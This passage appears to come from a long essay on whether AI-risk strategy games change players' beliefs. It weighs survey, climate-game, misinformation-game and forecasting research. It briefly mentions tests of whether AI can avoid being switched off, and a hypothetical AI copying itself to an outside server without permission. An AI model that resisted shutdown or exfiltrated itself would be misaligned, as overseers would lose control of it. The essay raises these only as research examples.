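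People may also have wanted to please the speakers. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and the organisers told the audience that they would compare answers from before and after, so people could guess which result would be welcome. Anonymous polling reduces this pressure but may not remove it. If ten of the people who moved up raised their answers by 20 points each only out of politeness, the true average rise was about 4.2 points.

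Players in a tabletop exercise probably feel this pressure more strongly. The audience at Harvard listened for an hour, while players spend four hours with a facilitator who has prepared a story for them and often designed the game. A survey sent a few days later by someone else would put less pressure on them.

The Harvard surveys also had no control group, so we can't separate the effect of Soares's arguments from the effect of thinking about extinction for an hour, or of answering the same question twice. A second audience that heard a sceptic, or a talk on another subject, would have helped. In some studies, news can also change people's minds between the two surveys, but that is a smaller concern here because little news reaches people during an hour in a lecture hall.

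Kestin and Soares report no later survey, so nobody knows whether the change lasted a week. A later survey would need a control group, because news could also change players' estimates in the meantime. Suppose players raise their estimate from 20% to 35% on the day of a game and give 30% six months later, while similar people who never played go from 20% to 28% over the same six months. The game would then account for only two points of the players' remaining ten-point increase. Without the control group, two-thirds of the game's original effect would seem to have lasted.

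### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute gave people far more time in an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the project, which ran in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. Eleven were experts in relevant fields who were worried about AI. The other 11 were sceptics, including nine superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting events).

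Over eight weeks, sceptical and concerned participants forecast the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. They also read and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
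|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The gap shrank by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its forecasts. Not all of that was due to the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. If nobody had asked for their reasons, anyone comparing surveys from before and after the project would have attributed this change to the discussions.

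The institute traces much of the remaining gap to different expectations about how long it will take AI to far surpass people, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. The first two are close to takeoff speed and alignment difficulty. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap well, since each group could summarise the other's arguments.

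The two groups also differed in their underlying habits of thought. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often harmed others, as when humans spread and many large mammals died out.

Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups' views closer. One of the best was whether tests by METR (then called ARC Evals) would show that AI had certain abilities to act on its own, including avoiding being switched off. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap. If a real test result would move these people so little, an invented breakthrough in a game ought to move them less.

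The two groups were much closer on the wider question of whether AI would cause severe harm, including large falls in population or wellbeing, over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the concerned group 40%.

### Why one group moved and the other didn't

The hour at Harvard changed more minds than the institute's eight weeks, but the people at Harvard who most resembled the institute's participants hardly moved either. Eight of the ten self-described experts gave the same answer both times, as did three-quarters of those who knew a great deal. Most of the change came from people who were new to some of the arguments. An hour is enough time to hear the main case for concern, and people who have heard it many times gain little from hearing it again.

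The institute had also recruited people because they disagreed strongly, and anyone easy to persuade would probably have settled on a more moderate view before the project began. Participants may have felt some loyalty to their side too. In both groups, one of the most informative signs of how a person's views would change was whether their peers' views changed. The institute thinks this is mostly because participants trust their peers' reasoning, but it can't rule out social pressure.

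The Harvard audience heard mainly from one side, although Kestin offered counterarguments. In the institute's project, two groups of equal size argued for opposite views, so even participants who gave weight to every argument might have finished with beliefs close to the ones they started with.

The questions differed in ways that affect the numbers. On Harvard's scale, the median sceptic would have chosen "under 5%" at both the start and the end. Kestin and Soares also told people to assume that companies would face little interference, so a concerned participant who had become more hopeful because policymakers were paying attention would have had no reason to give a lower answer at Harvard. For example, someone who puts the risk at 50% if companies face little interference and 10% otherwise, and thinks the two cases equally likely, would answer 50% to the Harvard question and 30% without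 that condition.

These results suggest that most Intelligence Rising players, who already worked in the field or were training for it, would change their overall estimate of the risk only slightly. Steven Adler's account of the AI 2027 exercise shows that an expert can still come away thinking differently, perhaps about how a crisis would unfold rather than how likely it is. Browser games can reach more newcomers, although many leave within minutes. Games also differ from lectures, and may persuade people in ways that neither study could detect.

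### Asking about speed and difficulty separately

A general question about risk would miss much of what a race game is supposed to teach. Suppose a player thinks there is a 20% chance of a fast takeoff, with a 40% risk of disaster if takeoff is fast and 5% if it is slow. The overall risk is 12%. After the game, the player puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 50% but is more hopeful about alignment. They now see a 19% risk if takeoff is fast and still 5% if it is slow. The overall risk remains 12%, so a survey that asked only about overall risk would show no change, even though two of the player's beliefs had changed.

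Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used a design that would be better suited to testing a game. 111 AI experts, mostly academics, rated nine statements, read one of four texts chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Three of the texts warned about dangerous technology. The fourth was a news article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk, so its readers served as a comparison group.

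Each statement covered a separate belief. Before the reading, 42% of the experts agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 35% agreed that people can always switch off AI systems that behave badly. Safety researchers disagreed with both much more strongly than other academics did.

Field did not ask about takeoff speed, which is a separate question from when AGI will arrive. Someone can expect AGI next year and still expect a slow takeoff after it. The study also had only about 28 people per text, so it could reliably detect only a large effect, roughly 0.9 points or more on the five-point scale if it compared only the answers given after reading.

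The coverage of these studies is patchy:

| Study | Game? | Takeoff speed | Alignment difficulty | General concern | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and Soares | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute | No | Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force in the world | Examined as a reason for disagreement | Yes | No |
| Field | No | Only whether AGI is too far away to worry about | Partly, through statements about control and AI's goals | Yes | Yes |
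| Sentient Futures | Yes | One participant's comment | No | Comments only | No |

A facilitator with more volunteers than places could easily create a comparison group by drawing lots for who plays this month and who waits until next month. Everyone would answer the same questions before the first session and again just before the second, so the answers from people still waiting would show how much opinions had changed without the game. The questions should go out before any preparatory reading. Sentient Futures recommends emailing players an essay on strategy in advance, and a survey handed out at the door would miss any change the essay had already caused.

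The researchers would also have to count sessions, not just players. Twelve people who have just played through the same simulated world war are likely to shift their beliefs in the same direction, so they provide less evidence than 12 people from separate sessions. If a fifth of the variation in how far players' beliefs move comes from which session they attended, 2,400 players in 200 sessions provide only about as much evidence as 750 independent players. That would still be more than eight times the number Kestin and Soares had, and RAND has already run 200 sessions.

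## Evidence from games about climate, misinformation and AI ethics

Researchers have tested serious games about other subjects on thousands of people, sometimes with a comparison group. World Climate, in which players negotiate cuts in greenhouse gas emissions on behalf of countries, is the closest to an AI race game. As in an AI race, everyone would benefit from restraint, but each side would rather the others held back.

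### A World Climate session

A session lasts one and a half to three hours. The facilitator plays the head of the United Nations and divides the players into six delegations: the United States, the EU, China, India, other developed countries and other developing countries. Each delegation gets a two-page memo about its emissions, public opinion and negotiating goals. Together, the delegations must keep warming by 2100 well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels.

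Each delegation decides when its emissions will stop growing, when they will start to fall and how fast. It also decides what to do about its forests and how much money to pay into a UN climate fund or request from it. After a round of bargaining, a representative of each delegation announces its pledge in a short speech. The facilitator enters the pledges into C-ROADS, a computer model of the climate, which displays the resulting warming in about a second.

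*Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018) reports that players' first pledges always fall short. These pledges often resemble the real ones made under the Paris Agreement and lead to about 3.3°C of warming. Many players are surprised to see carbon dioxide in the atmosphere keep rising after emissions start to fall.

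The facilitator explains this by comparing the atmosphere to a bathtub. People emit about twice as much carbon dioxide as oceans and plants remove. If emissions are 40 units a year and removal stays at 20, the level rises by 20 units a year. Cutting emissions to 30 still adds 10 a year, and the level stops rising only when emissions fall to 20. The delegations then negotiate again, see the new result and, if there is time, try a third round. A debriefing ends the session.

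### What players said before and after

Rooney-Varga and colleagues surveyed players at 39 sessions in eight countries between 2015 and 2017. The 2,042 participants ranged in age from 11 to over 75. The researchers analysed only first-time players whose two surveys they could match and who had answered at least 80% of the questions, which left 42% of the participants.

They put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect size is the average change divided by the standard deviation, and values of about 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 count as small, medium and large.

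| What the survey measured | Before | After | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that people are the main cause of climate change | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Understanding how carbon dioxide builds up | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Knowing the likely impacts | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Sense of urgency | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Hope | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Intention to act | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

The gains are small, but they cover knowledge, feelings and intentions. Players became both more worried and more hopeful, perhaps because they could improve on their first attempt. Half of them still got the bathtub question wrong afterwards.

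The least concerned third of players seemed to change most. Their sense of urgency rose from 0.59 to 0.69, while that of the most concerned third slipped from 0.88 to 0.87. Rooney-Varga and colleagues explain that people who start near the top of a scale have little room to rise. But people with unusually low or high scores on one survey tend to score closer to the average on the next, even if nothing has happened in between. If everyone's urgency rose by 0.045 and both groups' scores also drifted 0.055 towards the average, the results would match these figures exactly. About half of the gain among the least concerned could therefore be due to this drift rather than the game.

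Players whose feelings of urgency or hope rose more also tended to report a stronger intention to act, but gains in knowledge did not predict intention. The researchers conclude that people need to feel something as well as learn facts. That may be right, but players who enjoyed the session might also give stronger answers to every question about feelings and plans, even if their feelings did not affect their plans.

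Views also shifted among Americans who oppose government regulation of markets, a group more likely to doubt climate change. The share of them who said people were the main cause rose from 65% before playing to 82% afterwards. Among those who favour regulation, it rose from 86% to 91%. The gap between the groups on urgency halved, from 0.06 to 0.03.

Rooney-Varga and colleagues report no statistically significant difference between the two groups after play. Because they ran 104 tests, they used a very strict threshold, which reduces false positives but makes real differences easier to miss. The remaining gap in urgency (p = 0.004) would be significant at the usual threshold, so the game narrowed the political divide but did not close it.

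The study had no control group. It does address one weakness of the Harvard lecture surveys, whose audience had chosen to come. In the World Climate study, 44% of participants had to play as part of a course or programme unrelated to climate, and their results were similar.

### Trials with a comparison group

A trial at ten French universities provides firmer evidence that a climate game can change opinions. *Educational policies can strengthen climate coalitions* (Bradley, Chazottes and colleagues, 2026) tested a three-hour workshop called 2tonnes on 1,845 students. Students first calculate their own carbon footprints. They then play eight rounds of personal and collective decisions, trying to get emissions below two tonnes per person per year by 2050. After each round, a model shows how much their choices have helped.

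The workshop was compulsory, so the researchers couldn't exclude anyone. Instead, they randomly assigned each of the 167 workshops to survey its students either just before or just after the session. Each student answered only once that day, so nobody could remember an earlier answer and adjust it.

| Policy | Support before the workshop | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| A tax that doubles the price of beef | 34% | 6.7 points |
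| A ban on flights where a train or bus takes under six hours | 55% | 6.7 points |
| No meat in the university canteen | 36% | 6.8 points |

The effect is about 0.16 standard deviations, smaller than the gains in the World Climate surveys, although Bradley and colleagues note that most attempts to inform people about climate have effects of only 0.02 to 0.10. Students who felt closest to right-wing parties seemed to respond less, but the difference was clear only for the canteen.

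The students could also promise part of a possible €100 lottery prize to a climate charity. Although those who had just finished the workshop had become more willing to support costly policies, they offered €2.55 less on average than those who hadn't started, a difference that could easily be chance.

Support for the beef tax and the flight ban seems to have risen mainly because students came to believe that these policies would work. Another experiment suggests that players absorb what a model shows them about specific policies. *Simulating climate policies influences how laypersons evaluate the effectiveness of climate protection* (Landmann, Ziegler and Gaschler, 2024) reports an experiment in which people in Germany used En-ROADS, a simulator related to C-ROADS, alone for eight minutes, while a comparison group studied screenshots of it. Of the 249 people in the analysis, those who had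 used the simulator rated carbon pricing as more effective and renewable energy subsidies as less effective.

Using the simulator did not make people more concerned, more convinced of the urgency or more motivated to act. This may mean that the negotiations produce those changes in World Climate players. But eight minutes is short, and the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, which is larger than any effect in the World Climate table.

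Strong feelings alone don't seem to be enough either. Muradova and Beauvais (2025), in *Promoting Pro-environmental Beliefs and Behaviour*, had people play a text adventure for about 20 minutes as their future selves, trying to survive floods, fires and food shortages a century from now. A comparison group played a fantasy adventure about a hero. The study included 1,738 people in Britain and 1,290 in the United States.

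The climate game left players feeling sadder, more helpless and more empathetic. It barely changed their beliefs about climate change, their support for policies or their willingness to sign a petition, though British players became keener to discuss the subject. Players could not affect the climate in this game, whereas players of 2tonnes chose policies and saw their effects.

An AI game that relies on a frightening ending, such as the end of the world, may leave players shaken without changing their views about regulation. Trying out a treaty or a safety law in the game and seeing the result seems more likely to change those views.

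### How long the changes last

Six weeks after the French workshops, students who had completed their first survey before taking part supported the beef tax by 22 points more than in that survey. This is three times the effect measured on the day of the workshop, which is a reason for caution. Only 330 of the 1,845 students answered the later survey, and they were more left-wing and ate less red meat than the rest. All the students had taken the workshop by then, so the 22 points also include the effect of anything else that changed their minds.

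Rooney-Varga, Coleman and colleagues (2025), including five members of the World Climate team, followed people for longer after a related game, the Climate Action Simulation, which combines role-play with En-ROADS. *Interactive Role-Play with Climate Policy Simulation Can Motivate Evidence-Based Climate Action* reports that gains in knowledge and engagement among 1,246 participants lasted six months, regardless of their political values.

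Climate Interactive's *New Study* (2025) reports that many participants also took action that they attributed to the game. Climate Interactive makes the simulators, and its executive director co-wrote the study. People who remember a game fondly may also credit it with things they would have done anyway.

The MIT Sloan Sustainability Initiative describes interviews with 12 students, held between two weeks and nine months after they played World Climate. Most or all of them said they had gained knowledge and become more concerned. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common these changes are, but together with the six-month survey they make it plausible that a single afternoon of play can have a lasting effect.

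### Why AI games are different

World Climate uses C-ROADS, a climate model that scientists can test. The model closely reproduces the climate record since 1850, and its projections for the rest of this century agree with those of larger models. Players who doubt it can change its assumptions, such as how strongly the planet responds to carbon dioxide, and run it again.

Nobody can test a model of AI takeoff against past takeoffs, because there haven't been any. Even METR's estimate of the current speed-up at one company varies widely with the analysis. Designers have to guess how difficult alignment is, roll dice for it or let the player choose.

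The French and German results make this difference more worrying. If players come to support a policy because they saw it succeed in a game, they will do so whether or not the game's model is sound. In The Choice Before Us, Tool AI wins because the game's designer decided it would. A game with the opposite rule might persuade players just as well that Tool AI is hopeless.

It is also harder to tell whether a change in beliefs about AI risk is an improvement. A World Climate player who comes to accept that people cause global warming has moved towards the scientific evidence, while a player who raises their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 1% to 10% has moved towards the concerned experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's project and away from the sceptics.

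The games' goals also differ. World Climate's delegations have conflicting interests but share one target, and nobody wins by making the others fail. In Intelligence Rising, players lose if a rival builds safe AI. World Climate players also get a second chance to improve their pledges, which may explain their increase in hope. An AI game that ends in catastrophe after one dice roll gives players no such chance.

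Some of what an AI game teaches can still be well established. For example, when several teams must each build a safe system, the chance that at least one fails rises with the number of teams. This is true however fast the takeoff is, just as the bathtub lesson is true under any climate policy. A designer could teach such points as facts and let players change the disputed numbers.

### Spotting lies or distrusting everything

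Misinformation games teach a skill that researchers can test against known answers. Many draw on inoculation theory, the idea that exposure to a weak dose of manipulation helps people resist stronger doses later. In *Bad News*, for example, players try to gain followers by spreading fake news without losing credibility. They learn to recognise tricks such as emotionally charged language.

The results so far are mixed. *Breaking the News* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested a two-player game on 47 people. One player is an influencer who promotes an unproven remedy during an epidemic, and the other is a journalist who tries to correct the claims. Five citizens, run by a language model, decide whom to trust. Players became better at identifying misinformation, but the study had no comparison group.

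Henderson's *The Misinformation Game* (2025) found no significant improvement in how 118 people rated news articles after playing Fake News, a card game in which a group works together to build a misleading article. An earlier study of the game had found a benefit. Henderson spent six months in the designers' research group, so the result did not come from a hostile critic. In interviews, players described learning from one another, which the article ratings may not have measured.

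Tang and colleagues designed their game to be replayed because the effects of many such games fade. How quickly they fade is less clear, and Henderson writes that much about the games' effectiveness over time is still unknown.

A common criticism is that misinformation games make people distrust all news instead of helping them tell true from false. Suppose a player judges 50 false headlines and 50 true ones. They reject 30 false and 10 true headlines before the game, then 40 false and 20 true ones after it. A test with only false headlines would show a gain, even though the player judges 70 of the 100 headlines correctly both times.

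Outside the test, this player may judge headlines less accurately, because most headlines people see are true. If 5 in 100 are false, the same change in habits cuts the share of correct judgements from 79% to 61%.

An AI game could similarly leave players more alarmed without improving their judgement. A player whose AI passes four safety tests and then causes a disaster might decide that all safety tests are worthless. But a failed test can be a strong warning even when a pass is weak evidence of safety, and a player who dismisses all tests would ignore that warning.

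Researchers could check for this by asking players, before and after a game, to rate how alarming they find several incidents, such as an AI copying itself to an outside server without permission or an AI getting a date wrong. Players who rate both as more alarming afterward have become more fearful, while those whose rating rises only for the first may have learned what to look for.

### Small studies of games about AI bias

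Games about bias in AI are closer in subject to AI race games, but the studies are very small. *Exploring algorithmic bias through games* (Li, 2025) tested Echoes of Algorithm on 42 university students. The player is a journalist investigating why a company's hiring software keeps rejecting a well-qualified woman. By questioning the personnel manager, an engineer and the chief executive, the player learns that the software copied the company's past prejudices.

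On a five-point scale, students' ratings of their own knowledge rose from 3.72 to 4.01, and their awareness that algorithms can be unfair rose from 3.40 to 3.83. Li gives effect sizes of 0.56 for knowledge and 0.49 for awareness. The effect size for knowledge would be about 0.42 if calculated as in the World Climate study, so effect sizes from different studies may not be directly comparable.

For most of the knowledge questions, students said whether they agreed with statements such as "I know what 'systemic bias' means", which measures confidence as much as knowledge. About 84% correctly identified an example of hiring bias afterwards, but they were not asked that question beforehand.

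Students also became less inclined to trust algorithms over people. The game's only hiring system is biased, so players get no practice telling a fair system from an unfair one. Their new distrust might be well founded, but the survey can't distinguish it from blanket suspicion.

*Designing Transformational Games to Support Socio-ethical Reasoning about Generative AI* (Solyst, Nakigozi and colleagues, 2026) describes a summer workshop where 16 teenage girls tried two games. In Diversity Duel, pairs compete to get the most diverse picture from an image generator using no more than six words. In Secret Agent, four players write a prompt together while one of them secretly tries to make the picture less diverse.

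| Question | Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are these good images? (Diversity Duel) | Yes | 10 | 5 |
| | No | 1 | 7 |
| "Bias in AI is not harmful" (Secret Agent) | Disagree | 7 | 13 |
| | Neutral | 9 | 2 |

These are big changes for such a small group. But for Diversity Duel, the girls judged pictures of doctors and nurses beforehand and pictures of executives and their assistants afterwards, so some of the change may come from the difference in pictures.

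Secret Agent was meant to teach that some bias is harmless or even necessary, because an image generator without learned associations would produce random pictures. But the survey question measured only whether players thought bias can do harm. One girl concluded in the discussion that bias is harmful "in any way", which is the opposite of the intended lesson. An AI race game could have the same problem if its designer wanted players to weigh risks against benefits but asked them only how worried they were.

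### Knowledge, attitudes and the debriefing

Reviews suggest that teaching people about a subject is easier than changing their attitudes or behaviour. Bradley and colleagues cite a review of climate programmes in schools that found large gains in knowledge but only small and inconsistent changes in attitudes. They also cite meta-analyses (pooled results from many studies) that rank education among the least effective ways to change how people treat the environment. These reviews cover education in general, not just games.

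The French workshop fits this pattern. Students' average score on two knowledge questions rose by 0.22, which is 22 percentage points if each answer was marked right or wrong. Support for costly policies rose by 7 points, and donations did not rise. World Climate fits less well, since participants' sense of urgency rose about as much as their knowledge, measured in standard deviations. It seems reasonable to expect players of AI games to remember what an evaluation is more often than they change their minds about regulation.

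It is hard to say which part of a session has these effects. Both World Climate and 2tonnes begin with a talk by the facilitator and end with a debriefing, so players may learn some of the material from those rather than from the game. Bradley and colleagues could measure only the effect of the whole workshop. The benefit of playing more than once is also unclear, because the World Climate study left out anyone who had played before.

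The French method of randomly timing the survey could help separate these parts. Some Intelligence Rising games take place in university courses, where everyone may have to play. An organiser with enough groups could survey a random third of them before the game, a third just after play and a third after the debriefing. Comparing the first two thirds would show the combined effect of the introduction and the game, and comparing the last two would show what the debriefing adds. If the debriefing works as Intelligence Rising's designers intend, players surveyed after it should be less likely to treat the game's fast timeline as a forecast than those surveyed just after play.

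## Whether play makes forecasts more accurate

Players may leave a game with a new sense of how risky AI is. The accuracy of that sense depends on how well people learn odds from a few runs and on whether the game's odds resemble the real ones.

### Learning odds from a few runs

Suppose each run of a game has a 10% chance of ending in disaster, and each player plays five times. About 59% of players (0.9⁵) would never see a disaster, 33% would see exactly one, and 8% would see two or more. No player would observe the true rate, because even one disaster in five runs is 20%. A player would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster.

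Five safe runs are therefore weak evidence of safety. If the risk were as high as 45% per run, one player in 20 would still get through all five. But people often act as if such a short record were stronger evidence than it is.

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Haifa choices between pairs of gambles. Half of the students read the odds. The others saw two unlabelled buttons, and each click showed them one outcome drawn from that button's gamble. They could click as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for money.

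One choice, which closely resembles the game above, was between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble loses slightly more on average (3.2 points). Only 36% of the students who read the odds took it, compared with 72% of those who clicked.

Most students clicked only about seven times per button. Averaged over six such problems, 78% of the students who clicked saw the rare outcome less often than its odds implied. In the gamble with the large loss, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than expected took the risk, compared with six of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected. The groups were small, but choices differed in the predicted direction in all six problems.

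Recent outcomes also had more influence on students' choices. The second half of a student's clicks predicted 75% of the final choices, while the first half predicted 59%. A disaster in a player's first run may therefore affect their judgement less than four later safe runs do.

Small samples don't fully explain why people give rare outcomes too little weight when choosing. In later experiments, people did this even after seeing rare outcomes as often as the true odds implied. Yet when researchers asked them how likely those outcomes were, their estimates were too high. A survey that asks players only for probabilities could therefore make them look more cautious than they would be when choosing.

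A player can also be unlucky early on. One player in ten meets a disaster in the first run, and those who then quit have seen no other outcome.

### Lucky escapes

A near-miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but, by luck, didn't. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager in a story. The manager's decisions led to success, a near-miss or failure, depending on the version. People rated the manager about the same after a near-miss as after a success, and only failure clearly changed their ratings.

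In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near-misses chose riskier options than people who didn't. One experiment was a computer simulation in which Dillon and Tinsley had students decide on each day's operations and rewarded them based on the results.

Becoming bolder after a safe run can be reasonable. A player who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 50% should estimate it at 30%, then lower that to about 24% after one safe run. But a player who already knows that the risk is 10% has no reason to change that estimate. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether people were learning from the evidence in this way, and concluded that near-misses made a choice feel safer without necessarily changing the probability that people calculated.

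Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that both professional risk experts and the general public took fewer precautions after near-misses involving floods or hurricanes. Experience in the field doesn't seem to prevent this reaction.

However, the effect of a near-miss depends on what people notice about it. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), Dillon and Tinsley told people about a hurricane threat. Those who heard about an earlier near-miss that did no harm were less likely to protect themselves than those who heard about none. An earlier near-miss with obvious damage did not have this effect. Schneier, in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes related research by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, who found that people underestimate later danger when they see a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur, but are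 more likely to take precautions when they see it as a disaster that almost happened.

Many winners of AI games have had a near-miss. In the AI Launch Game, someone who survives the roll at a Power of 947,000 and goes on to win may remember the win as good judgement more than luck. In the quarterly example, some players avoided disaster even though their AI was badly aligned. A results screen that simply congratulates these players hides how close they came to disaster. Showing them what their AI was close to doing would give them a better reason to be careful next time.

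### When nearly every run ends badly

A designer may also make disaster very common, because it is dramatic. If 90% of runs end in disaster, 73% of people who play three times will see only disasters. They may leave with much higher estimates of the real risk, especially if the endings are vivid.

People can also give too much weight to a disaster they have only heard about. *Super-underweighting of rare events* (2016) notes that researchers usually explain this by the attention a rare event attracts simply because people know it is possible. Rare events also affect people's choices more when people who already have some experience are told the odds, particularly if that experience is short. A facilitator's account of how AI could end the world may therefore most affect someone who has played only once.

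The designer could reduce both problems by stating the odds and letting people play 30 short runs. Players would then have a good idea of how often the game ends in disaster. But if that happens in 10% of runs and the real risk is 40%, a player who learns the game's odds exactly and applies them to the world is still wrong by 30 percentage points.

### Predicting what people will do

Race games also show players how people behave under pressure, and there is much better evidence that role-play can predict this. In 1999, the New Zealand government split up its electricity generator. Contact Energy, a private competitor, wanted to know how the new companies would behave, so its executives played those companies' managers in simulated electricity trading. The executives ignored the results, which contradicted their beliefs about the market. According to one Contact Energy manager, the role-play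 turned out to be right.

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) tested role-playing on six real conflicts that few participants were likely to recognise. Everyone received a description of the conflict and chose the most likely decision from a list. Some people used only their own judgement, and others were game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically. The role-players, mostly students, each took one person's part and acted out the conflict until their group reached a decision or ran out of time. Green counted a forecast as correct if it matched what the real parties had decided.

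| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists seeking government support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| A manufacturer's proposal for commercial cooperation | 33% | 5% | 31% | 75% |
| American football players' pay | 25% | 27% | 29% | 60% |
| A steel company's investment | 33% | 29% | 22% | 59% |
| A drug company and its customers | 20% | 34% | 84% | 76% |
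| Nurses' pay | 33% | 68% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 27% | 28% | 37% | 64% |

The game theorists did better than the role-players only in the drug company case, where nobody played the customers. *Role Play Works* reports that, excluding that case, average accuracy was 28% for game theorists, 27% for unaided judgement and 61% for role-play.

Six conflicts are a small sample, and a different selection might have suited the game theorists better. In *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, Green (2004) therefore combined five conflicts from the earlier research with three of kinds that game theorists prefer. Across all eight, role-players were right 62% of the time, game theorists 31% and students using their own judgement 32%. This largely answers the objection about selection, though the same researcher ran both studies.

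The game theorists may also have been unrepresentative, since Green first wrote to 558 people and got usable answers from 21. But respondents with more experience were no more accurate, nor were those who spent longer on the task.

J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher and not the Armstrong of the race model, argued in *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment* that the biases in the first study's design favoured game theory. His assessment isn't independent, because 119 of the study's 158 role-plays came from research by him and his co-workers.

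Another possible explanation is that groups think better than individuals. Each role-play used about six people to produce one forecast, while a game theorist worked alone. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, found no apparent benefit from collaboration or expertise, which makes this explanation less likely. It also tested structured analogies, in which forecasters systematically compare a conflict with similar ones from the past. Forecasters using this method were right 45% of the time, more often than unaided experts but less often than role-players.

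One limitation is that the real decision was always on the list, so nobody had to think of it. In an AI crisis, the most important decision may be one that no designer has thought to include.

### From real conflicts to imagined ones

According to J. Scott Armstrong, role-play works best when two parties in conflict respond to a large change. A race between the United States and China seems to fit. But Green's role-players acted out real situations, using descriptions written by informed observers, while the writers of an AI game have to invent the situation. Even if role-play correctly predicts how Washington would respond to the theft of an AI model, it doesn't show how likely the theft is.

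A single session is also an unreliable forecast. In Green's first study, about a third of the role-plays ended in a different decision from the real one, but most groups matched the real decision in five of the six conflicts. Organisers who run the same crisis many times can therefore learn more than the players, who usually see it once. RAND has run hundreds of sessions using a few fixed scripts, so it could record each group's main recommendation as a forecast and check it if a similar crisis occurs.

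Green also did not test whether role-players became better forecasters. Green used each group's decision as the forecast, regardless of what its members believed afterwards. Contact's executives saw an accurate forecast and rejected it. A player who sees three rivals cut their safety testing may similarly decide that those three people were reckless and that real companies would behave better.

None of this evidence concerns technology. Role-players can draw on what they know about pride, fear and bargaining, but acting out a company's board meeting gives them no new information about how quickly AI can improve its own algorithms. A player who leaves the AI 2027 exercise expecting rivals to race has seen people choose to race. But a published forecast sets the pace of AI progress in the game, so a player who leaves expecting superintelligence within a year has mostly learned that forecast's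 timeline.

If a game's timeline for AI progress is wrong, its predictions about people can also be wrong, because players' advice depends on how much time they think they have, as it did in RAND's sessions. If AI progresses much more slowly than it does in the game, real governments will have time that the players didn't have to hold elections and hearings and to reconsider their decisions.

### What does improve forecasts

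The best evidence on improving forecasts comes from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes its first two years, in which thousands of people estimated the probabilities of 199 political and economic events, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012. Participants could revise each estimate until the question closed.

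The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome. Lower scores are better. If someone gives an event a 90% chance and it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it doesn't happen, the score is 1.62. Someone who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned some forecasters to about 45 minutes of training in probability. The training taught them to look at how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence. They also assigned some people to work in teams. At the end of the first year, they put the most accurate 2% into teams of their own and called them superforecasters.

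These are the average scores in the second year, for questions that stayed open for at least a month:

| Forecasters | First week | Last week |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| In a team, no training | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.07 |

A forecaster who puts 52% on the outcome that occurs in a yes-or-no question gets a score of 0.46. Training raised that probability to about 54% for people working alone, and untrained teams reached 56%. Superforecasters reached 65%, but they were unusually good before they joined their new teams, so teamwork explains only part of their lead.

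Training had a small but persistent benefit. Over the four years of the tournament, trained forecasters scored 6% to 12% better than untrained ones. Looking for comparable past events was the technique most clearly associated with accuracy. It helps with questions such as whether a government will pass an AI law this year, but is much harder to apply to takeoff speed because no takeoff has happened.

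Returning for another year didn't significantly improve forecasters' accuracy, but those who updated their forecasts more often on each question tended to do better. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), a study of 743 of the forecasters, also found that the more accurate ones updated more often and spent more time deliberating. People who care about a subject may both update more and know more, so this doesn't prove that updating made them more accurate.

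Participants could also see their scores. Since the researchers didn't withhold scores from a comparison group, the tournament can't show how much this feedback helped. Other studies have found that feedback can improve calibration.

Games provide quick feedback too, but only about their own rules. In a browser game, players could give a probability before every safety test and see their Brier score after 20 tests. That might teach them to notice when they are overconfident. They would still need feedback on real events to find out whether their beliefs about AI were accurate.

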